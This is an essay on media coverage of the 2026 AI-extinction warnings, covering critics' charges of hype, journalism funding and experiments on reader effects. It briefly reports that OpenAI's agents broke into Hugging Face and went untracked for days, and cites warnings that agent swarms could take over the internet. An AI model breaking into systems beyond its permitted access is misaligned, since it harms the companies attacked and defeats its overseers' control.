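Amodei's proposals fit this reading. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), from the news agency ANI, lists three: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit an evaluator without giving up much of its lead, but it could lose much of that lead by slowing down alone.

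Even the reports that blamed a race rarely said which safeguards the competitors had given up. TechCentral.ie came closest, reporting that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before its release, but it did not say whether a rival's schedule influenced the decision. The Raine family's lawyers had given a date, named a competitor and described a shortened test. Coxon's post contained none of these details, so reporters would have had to ask him for them.

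Trump, meanwhile, used the race as an argument against slowing down. A Fox News headline quoted him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins!" A viewer could therefore have heard the race described in the same week as both the danger and the reason to continue.

These examples are too few to give a percentage, but they suggest that critics who say the news ignores competitive pressure are wrong about this episode, at least in print. Researchers could check this the same way as for the Raine lawsuit, by recording which first-week reports kept the word "racing" and which also explained how the race was affecting safety.

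### Critics who call it a sales pitch

The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, calls the whole episode false. He says the press told the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. In his view, this helped companies exaggerate their products, win laws that protect them and distance their executives from their own bad decisions. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. O'Connell also thinks that apocalyptic talk serves the industry's need for capital, and The New Republic points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

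Bode's summary of the coverage does not match the words quoted from NBC and ABC. Guthrie and Muir did not say that software was conscious, and both attributed the danger to people who work on AI. Bode is more convincing about the evidence. Ball reports that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face breach. The breach is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its agents for days, but poor evidence about extinction, which would require many further steps that Coxon did not describe.

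Evidence about motives is weak on both sides. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the same suspicion about investment but acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. A few days of share prices are weak evidence about long-term investors. Coxon was also accusing Anthropic of recklessness, which is an unlikely way to promote the company, and Ball, who has little patience with the warnings, believes that both Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. A sincere warning can still be good for business, so whether the claim has support matters more to a reporter than whether the speaker profits from it.

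In *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?*, Fabrice Epelboin (2026) raises the possibility of an orchestrated campaign to influence regulation and protect America's closed AI models from Chinese models that anyone can download. Bonilla accuses the networks of campaigning for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The post, the newspaper story and the CNN interview all came on one day, so somebody clearly planned the publicity. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and the timing is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI was involved.

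AI companies have an interest in how AI is regulated. Zeteo describes a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic's support gives reporters a reason to ask who would benefit from the bill, though it would also apply to Anthropic's models.

### Critics who call it a distraction

Lennard argues in The Intercept that it doesn't matter whether the executives believe their warnings, because talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from the harm AI already does. She mentions data centres, AI in warfare and the wealth of the companies' owners. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. The harms Ball lists are fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes. Gebru and others made the same objection to the one-sentence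 statement in 2023.

To show that coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harm, a researcher would need to count stories of both kinds before, during and after the wave. The counts by Allaham and colleagues stop nearly two years too early. Lennard's examples of public resistance link to reports and commentary that the New York Times and the Guardian published between 31 August and 8 September. These show that large outlets were covering data centres and AI in classrooms just before Coxon's post dominated the news, but they don't cover the fortnight that followed. Experiments can separately test whether warnings of extinction make readers care less about other harms.

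The dispute is partly about which stories count as present harm. Lennard treats the warnings as speculation about the future, but the breach had already happened to a real company and did not involve superintelligence. A report on OpenAI's security failures would have satisfied both Ball and many of the people who worry about extinction.

### Critics who call it partisan panic

On the American right, Fox News accused the broadcast networks of peddling "forecasts, not facts" to frighten viewers. On 15 September, NewsBusters, a website run by the conservative Media Research Center, published Bonilla's attack on ABC and NBC. Two weeks later, Curtis Houck's *We Are DOOMED* (2026) mocked ABC and CBS for their reaction to a White House summit on AI that had produced no government regulation.

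Fox's breakfast programme opened with an alarming "Doomsday warning!", but by Fox's own account the segment that followed included a guest's description of the Hugging Face breach, which had already happened. Muir opened with what the president had said that day. Bonilla also found CBS more nuanced than its competitors, which fits poorly with the idea of a single campaign by liberal media.

Complaints that the warnings are exaggerated don't look partisan. Jacobin and The Intercept, on the left, find the warnings as overblown as NewsBusters does on the right. Fox had Coxon on the air, and its media podcast covered his warning on 11 September in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026). In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets had mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones.

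Trump probably made the story partisan by calling it a hoax. Newscasts could then present it as a conflict between the president and the technology companies. Such a story is easy to tell and gives viewers a side to take, but it does not help them judge whether the warnings are right.

### Too few answers

In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Irish Times media columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) makes the more modest complaint that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". This criticism holds up best. On 9 September, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate. Hinton called it "not unreasonable", and according to Prospect, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball writes that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

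Some outlets also misreported Hubinger's estimate. Muir credited the 10 percent to a former researcher, although Hubinger had not left Anthropic. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, to 2036, while Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", meaning 2030, and gave no probability. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined the two statements into a single forecast, by a "whistleblower", of a more than 10 percent chance before the next football World Cup. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the summer of 2030 would be about 4 percent. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but the newspaper attributed to him, or to Coxon, a much more frightening claim than either had made.

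The same article also addresses how anyone could know, a question Derbyshire did not ask. The philosopher Carissa Véliz compares two sets of forecasts. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A study of 89 other forecasters and experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The dates and outcomes differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but those differences alone would hardly explain so large a gap. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer and that the spread mainly shows that nobody knows. She also makes a structural point that holds whichever forecast is right: the people who bear most of the risk are not the ones who decide to take it. She compares those who do decide to the bankers of the 2008 financial crisis.

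Readers who looked for answers could therefore find some, though viewers of a two-minute television report were much less likely to hear them. Mint's explainer on how AI might kill people appeared on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, and the Hindustan Times article states that most experts in the industry do not expect extinction. The public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode to the dispute, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

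### What reporters could say in reply

Journalists can defend the coverage without taking a position on extinction. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company. Employees of Anthropic said publicly that they feared their own work, the chief executives of three competing companies called for a slowdown, and the president dismissed them. These events were news whether or not AI ever kills anyone, and an editor who ignored them because the warnings might be hype would have been making a judgement about AI that few editors are qualified to make. A TechCentral.ie column compares AI to "grey goo" and other forgotten scares, but concedes that alarms from a technology's own makers are new.

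This answers the charge that journalists invented a panic, but it does less to answer the complaint about expertise. The linguist Emily Bender objected to how journalists decided who counted as an expert, and Prospect says journalists believed industry insiders uncritically and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". But insiders know some things well and others hardly at all. Coxon was a good witness to what colleagues said in private and how two companies made decisions, although Bode points out that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Like everyone else, he had no special knowledge of the probability of human extinction.

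TechCentral.ie quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Reporters could have checked this claim with an anonymous survey. Interviewers could also have asked Coxon which safety work Anthropic or OpenAI had cut short, who made that decision and which rival they had in mind. The interview questions that Ball, Prospect and Fox News quote are about how worried people should be and how the world might end.

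### Coverage since October

After the White House summit, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies had accepted a voluntary agreement. This outcome is so far consistent with Bode's prediction on 24 September that the warnings would not lead to regulation in the public interest.

Some later coverage examined the September claims more closely. In October the Guardian asked outside experts to assess six statements about AI, and MK.ru's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) summarises the results in Russian. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus said Amodei's fears deserved attention but called this claim absurd, partly because so much of the internet runs on the well-defended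 systems of a few large companies. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, also rejected the claim and blamed the July breach on poor human supervision and on computing power that only OpenAI had. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that percentage estimates of the chance of extinction are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them.

This was the questioning critics had wanted in September, but it came about a month late and probably reached a smaller audience. It also treated the claims as predictions to check one by one. Khlaaf's objection to Hubinger's number does not apply to Coxon's accusation that two companies were racing, a claim about the present that documents and witnesses could settle.

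Zeteo used the September warnings to argue for nationalising AI companies, which would change who profits from the AI race and might end it, at least within the United States. On 26 October, The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) placed the warnings in a long line of doomsday predictions about new technology. The comparison is a reasonable caution against panic. But only people who survived the earlier predictions can make it, and it offers little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed its security.

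## Newsroom evidence: who is quoted, who pays and why stories look alike

Haste and a reliance on company announcements probably explain much of what AI news leaves out. Jacob Coxon's warning made national news the day he posted it, but nobody can find out in an afternoon which safety test a company cut short, or whether a rival's launch was the reason. Critics also blame money from philanthropists who fear AI or from AI companies that pay publishers. So far, they have mostly shown who paid whom, not that the payments changed an article.

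### From announcement to article

A story about a new AI model usually goes through four steps, and each makes an event easier to report than a slow cause:

1. The company announces the model. It either publishes a post without warning or briefs reporters under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour. The company therefore chooses the date and supplies the first facts. Reporters under the same embargo work from the same material and publish at the same minute.
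2. Reporters collect reactions from an analyst, a professor or a campaigner who can answer within an hour or two. These people can say what the launch might mean, but they have rarely seen the company's testing schedule.
3. Other outlets follow with their own versions, usually built on the same facts.
4. Another company announces something, and reporters move on before anyone knows how well the first model worked.

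This sequence leaves out shortened safety tests because they happen before the launch, the company has no reason to mention them, and employees who do may lose their jobs.

In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and what the tradeoffs were. By the time anyone can answer those questions, she says, "we've often moved on to the next new thing." She blames the pace of releases, newsrooms' lack of money and an industry that penalizes stories for being a day late. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic describes a "swarming effect", in which journalists whose social media feeds are full of one subject feel that everyone is discussing it. The article also cites Felix Simon, an Oxford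 researcher who wrote in 2023 that AI coverage first splits into utopian and dystopian stories and becomes more nuanced only after some months.

These are informed opinions from two interviews and an older essay. Researchers could measure the pattern fairly easily by counting, for fifty launches, how many of the outlets that covered each one returned within a year to check the company's claims.

Newsrooms, like AI companies, face competitive pressure to move quickly. A newspaper that spends three weeks investigating an AI company's testing schedule can lose readers to rivals that publish sooner. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in 2024 that competition between media companies discourages in-depth work, because shallow or sensational stories cost less and often attract more attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an essay by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt,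 quotes Lee and includes claims about readership. Microsoft's Kevin Scott called Kevin Roose's column about the company's Sydney chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of the New York Times. A Guardian writer said his article on worst cases for AI drew five times as many readers as its companion on best cases.

One of her examples complicates this. Ian Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared, and its headline calls AI development a race. Editors therefore need not assume that competition bores readers, at least when the story also raises the possibility of human extinction.

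Weiss-Blatt also asked AI reporters why their coverage is so much more extreme than earlier coverage of social media. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed to a lifetime of science fiction. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that one of the main functions of news is to hold people accountable, and that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't do that. If so, a reporter looking for bad news has a good reason to ask about shortened tests, though it is harder to find someone who knows about them.

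### Who gets to interpret AI

Company announcements were already driving British coverage of AI in 2018, when J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen studied it for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia. "Unique" suggests that a chief executive quoted in twenty articles counted once, so industry's share of all quotations could have been quite different.

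The newer and more detailed study is by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. They examined which people and groups have *standing*, meaning that they appear in the news as speakers who interpret an issue and not just as its subject. They took one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. A search for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents from November 2020 to November 2022 found 2,594 articles, of which 1,588 interpreted AI in some way. Eleven people coded each interpretation and who had offered it. The researchers then ran software on the articles and compared the results:

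| Who speaks | Coded by hand | Coded by software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Experts who are not scientists | 6.3% | almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Citizens, interest groups, the military and courts | about 3% | about 12% |

The two columns disagree because they count different things. The software looked for names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, so "The Senate passed a bill on AI" counts for politicians, although no senator has interpreted anything. If the reporter adds that the bill is too weak, the software finds no name and misses the journalist. The hand-coded column is therefore the better guide to standing. CSET's counts of the organisations mentioned alongside the competition frame need the same caution, since an article can mention a company without reporting anything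 it said.

With journalists left out, business had about 36 percent of the remaining interpretations and scientists about 31 percent. This roughly agrees with the British study, but the more important result may be the 62.6 percent. Reporters supplied most of the interpretation themselves, so they can't blame their sources entirely if competitive pressure is missing. (They may of course have learned that interpretation from sources they didn't quote.)

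The human coders and the software also produced different results on tone. In both sets of results, the most common frame was progress, which covers AI's usefulness and its concrete dangers. The human coders judged most uses of this frame favourable to AI, while the software classified most as unfavourable. Zai and colleagues think the software lacked the context to recognise individual positions. A finding that AI news is "mostly negative" may therefore depend on whether people or software did the coding.

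The study has limits. Coders agreed moderately well (a kappa of about 0.7), and the sample ends 13 days before ChatGPT came out. The codebook has no category for competitive deployment pressure. It lists the fear that a country will fall behind in global AI competition as an economic worry, which is the contest version of the race. It also groups speakers by field, so a chief executive who praises a product and an engineer who resigns over it would presumably both count as business, though they are very different sources for a reporter trying to learn about shortened tests.

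### Does uncritical coverage build hype?

Nielsen argues that industry sources lead AI news and that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value, which adds to the hype. He also cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices and a review of 30 studies in which most researchers described coverage as largely positive and framed in economic terms.

He has better evidence that industry leads the coverage than that reporters are credulous. A reporter can quote a company to contradict it, and Vicsek and colleagues found some critical articles even among those that quoted only vendors. Showing that such coverage also raises investors' or customers' expectations would require studying those people rather than articles.

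Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research came before generative AI. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent concerned positive uses, and Ryazanov and colleagues found more talk of danger after ChatGPT's launch. These findings weaken the claim that coverage is mostly positive. The claim that industry leads coverage has held up better, because many of the most prominent warnings of September 2026 also came from people at AI companies. Whether the companies promise benefits or warn of catastrophe, reporters still cover what the technology might do, and the companies still set the timing.

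### The Tarbell Center

One proposed remedy for hurried, company-led reporting is outside funding for slower work. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that began in 2022, provides this on a large scale. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME. Hosts need not pay the fellows' salaries, because the center offered fellows $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for experienced people (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*).

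Tarbell also pays for individual stories. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, lists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 in six areas, including accountability reporting on leading AI companies and AI developments in China. In October 2026 the centre added grants for whole newsrooms and series, and Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that it aims to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that the first $480,000 goes to a podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR. Its hosts are Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who wrote the Sydney column.

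Coefficient Giving supplied 89 percent of the roughly $26 million that Tarbell has received from 11 funders since 2022, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. The foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good and considers AI one of the greatest dangers. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who regards advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence, gave 8 percent. Transformer, whose article disputed the story of a race with China, is a Tarbell project and also gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, as its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses.

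Tarbell's rules give fellows and their host newsrooms full control over what they publish. The centre also says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

### The case against Tarbell, and the answers

The dispute became public in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then complained to NBC about the reporter's funding. Tarbell had paid the reporter, and one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which the NBC article mentioned. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

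OpenAI's complaint about disclosure had some merit, but the institute it complained about is a minor funder, whose $150,000 is less than 1 percent of what Tarbell has received. Tani also writes that OpenAI did not object to the reporting itself. His outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

In June 2026, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* called the Tarbell centre an influence operation and calculated that it pays an average of more than $7,600 for each story it supports. The article conceded that no public memo shows Tarbell giving orders to reporters, but argued that none is needed, because a funder that decides which proposals get money already exercises editorial power.

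The $7,600 grant is less remarkable than the headline makes it sound. Grants can cover any reporting cost, including a journalist's time, and at the fellowship's lowest rate $7,600 would pay for about six and a half weeks of work. An investigation into a testing schedule could easily take that long. The Dossier also says that readers have no way of knowing why a funded story exists, but it opens with the line at the end of such stories that tells readers who paid.

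The argument about selection is much better. Even if Tarbell leaves every article alone, it can affect the news by deciding who gets to write one, and a three-month course could influence which risks a young reporter considers important. A rule against interfering with copy doesn't address either possibility. According to Creative Writing News, the "independent panel" that judges the reporting grants includes Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's Transformer, and Newton, whose podcast has now received money under the separate programme for newsrooms. The Dossier adds that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

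TIME published its cover story *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), by Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo, in the week after Coxon's resignation. In September 2026, Townhall, a conservative website, objected that Booth and Perrigo were "affiliated" with Tarbell and that TIME had "reportedly" not told its readers. Townhall relies on a post on X whose author says that Tarbell funds both reporters. Neither Townhall nor the post gives dates, and "affiliated" could describe a placement that ended long ago.

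TIME had hosted Tarbell fellows, four by Tani's count. In a staff memo published two weeks before the cover, TIME (2026) said that Booth had joined in 2024 and was becoming a staff writer, but did not mention Tarbell. If the centre was still paying either reporter in September, TIME should have disclosed it. The case for disclosure is weaker if the payments had stopped, though TIME could easily have added a sentence. TIME does not appear to have answered the charge publicly.

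Other funding arrangements have been more open. TIME (2023) announced the Outrider Foundation's support for a fellowship on nuclear security and named the fellow. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, Understanding AI told subscribers that one of its reporters was moving from Tarbell funding to its own payroll that day.

Tarbell gave its general answer during the first dispute, when its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the centre keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He added that OpenAI was attacking independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. Tani credits Tarbell fellows with legitimate scoops, including work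 that was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view.

### Money from AI companies

Some publishers also have financial ties to the companies they cover. TIME signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI in June 2024 that gives ChatGPT access to its archive, according to TRT World's *Architects of AI chosen as Time's 2025 'Person of the Year'*. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, had reached a deal with OpenAI a month earlier. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission.

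A publisher that has a deal with OpenAI has an interest in the company succeeding and renewing the deal, while one that is suing OpenAI would benefit if judges and the public came to see the company as reckless. Townhall mentions only the philanthropic money, although TIME had ties that might influence it in either direction.

Access can matter as much as payment. In its memo, TIME advertises "unprecedented access inside the company" for a cover story on OpenAI and reporting from inside Anthropic for another. It also plans a forum in Washington and more events with AI leaders. A magazine that depends on executives for interviews and conference panels has a reason not to annoy them, even if they pay it nothing.

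Publishers can make the same reply as Tarbell, that reporters don't negotiate contracts and lawyers don't edit articles. The Institute for Nonprofit News's standards, reproduced on Proof News' *Donors* page, call for a firewall between coverage decisions and "sources of all revenue", which covers licensing deals as well as foundation grants. Anyone who trusts the firewall with OpenAI's money but not Moskovitz's, or the reverse, would need a reason to treat the two differently.

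A few articles don't fit the suspicion that financial interests shape coverage. The New York Times was suing OpenAI when it published the first report on Adam Raine's death, yet the report left out the damaging claim about rushed tests. TIME had a contract with OpenAI when it named the "Architects of AI" its 2025 Person of the Year. The title was flattering, but the cover story discussed the Raine case. These examples suggest that financial interests don't dictate every article, though they could still have a smaller effect that would show up only in a larger sample.

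### How to find out whether money changes the news

The Dossier and Townhall infer influence from who paid, but neither compares funded articles with similar ones that had no outside funding. Simply comparing outlets that have AI company deals with those that don't would also be misleading. The Wall Street Journal's AI coverage was already friendlier than the Washington Post's in 2021–22, before News Corp had a deal with OpenAI, so friendly Journal coverage in 2026 would be weak evidence that the deal had an effect.

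Researchers should compare changes instead. Suppose that critical articles rise from 20 to 25 percent of AI coverage at a newspaper that signs a deal, and from 40 to 55 percent at one that does not. The later figures differ by 30 points, but 20 of those existed before the deal. The deal could explain at most the other 10, if the two papers would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Tarbell's grants allow a neater test because judges evaluate the applications. Journalists who just missed a grant should resemble those who just received one, so researchers could compare what both groups published in the following year. They could record how often each article mentions extinction, a rival's launch or a shortened test. This would show whether the money produces more alarm, as Tarbell's critics say, more of the slow reporting that Porto finds missing, or both. It wouldn't show how the focus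 areas affect who applies.

### Should reporters describe the movements behind their sources?

Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to explain the ideas behind their sources as well as the funding. She argues that effective altruism and rationalism, an overlapping movement that grew up around the LessWrong forum, are behind most warnings of AI catastrophe, and that reporters quote these warnings without saying so. Whenever a story raises fears of AI out of control, she wants them to ask who is giving the warning, which framework shaped it and who funds that person's work. Her example is the Future of Life Institute, which received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. A reader who takes it for a small charity will misjudge its lobbying.

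The philosopher Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru argue more broadly that effective altruism and rationalism belong to a family of related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, that have inspired people who are building AGI as well as people who fear it. Some of Weiss-Blatt's own evidence supports this. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that its ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Yet she separates optimists who "build" from doomsayers who try to stop them. If Habryka is right, an article about a company's launch needs the same background on these ideas as an article about a warning.

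The main reply is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Weiss-Blatt writes that the validity of the catastrophic scenarios "hardly matters" at this point, but for readers it matters most. The label would also badly fit speakers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their names in neural network research and came to their public warnings late in their careers. An ideological explanation also leaves out a point from Karen Hao, one of the reporters Weiss-Blatt interviewed, who says that long-term worries grow out of real harms people can already see.

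Background on a source is most useful when readers can't check the claim, as with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, and less useful when the claim is about what a company did. Townhall reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from another Moskovitz programme. That may help explain how he came to worry about AI, but a reporter who wants to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting tests to beat each other would learn more from his former colleagues.

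## Experiments: what reports of AI risk do to readers

Two of the critics' four claims are about readers: that they get the wrong idea of the cause, and that a report explaining competitive pressure would leave them better off. Who paid for an article and who is quoted in it may explain its contents, but testing its effect on readers takes experiments. Those done so far suggest that warnings of extinction make people take extinction somewhat more seriously but don't reliably make them worry less about present harm. Describing AI in human terms seems to change little by itself. Nobody appears to have tested the critics' remedy, an article about companies that cut safety tests because of a rival.

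### What random assignment adds

Suppose a poll finds that people who read articles about AI causing human extinction consider AI more dangerous than other people do. The articles may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have sought out the articles. Experiments can separate these explanations by assigning articles at random. If the groups are large, they start out much alike in politics, education and existing fears, so a clear difference afterwards most likely comes from the text.

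In most experiments on AI news, paid volunteers read something once and fill in a questionnaire straight away, and any effect may be gone in a week. They read what the researchers give them, though at home they might scroll past it, and they may guess which answers the researchers want. They usually hear only one side, whereas television viewers in September 2026 heard both the warnings and the president's dismissal of them. Supporting regulation on a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice. A finding of no effect has similar limits, because a year of headlines may have an effect even if five headlines did not.

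### Do extinction warnings distract from present harm?

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that stories about superintelligence may distract from pressing issues. Timnit Gebru and Natasha Lennard have made the same objection.

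The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms could be about readers, who might worry less about biased software after reading an article on extinction. It could also be about institutions. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that talk of existential harm shifts money and legislators' attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers in three experiments with 10,800 people:

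- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

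Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated each for *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* within the next ten years and *impact* if the outcome occurred. In Study 3 they used all three measures.

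The table shows the difference in average ratings between the group that read extinction headlines and the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so the last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p |
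|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
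| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks rose among readers shown extinction headlines, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted readers from those risks. Only the rise in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. The seventh rating, the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment.

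Study 3 did not reproduce that fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so five headlines are unlikely to have a large distraction effect among Americans on Prolific. The fall in Study 2 may have been due to chance, or it may have come mainly from the British participants, who made up half of that study's sample and were absent from Study 3's all-American one.

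In Study 3, people rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. The likelihood result is hardly surprising, because biased decisions and misinformation already happen.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. She was less careful on social media, where she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the finding, and argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another.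 The rise in Study 1 fits this idea, but the smaller rises in Study 3 could be due to chance.

The ratings also don't require participants to choose between risks, since someone can give every risk a 9. Newspapers have to choose what goes on the front page, and legislatures have to choose how to use a limited number of days. Rankings come closer to these choices because they force people to put one risk above another. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies, but their article reports only ratings.

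### Editors, legislators and funders

Researchers cannot randomly choose which parliaments receive extinction warnings, so the evidence about institutions is observational. Most of it comes from 2023, when the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction brought the subject into the news.

US policymakers still addressed present harms after the warnings, which counts against the claim that the warnings distracted them. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights between June and November. Britain's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and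 fairness. The organisers replied that other international processes and national governments could handle the remaining harms better, which is a sensible division of labour if those bodies address them.

Funding for groups that focus on present harm also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

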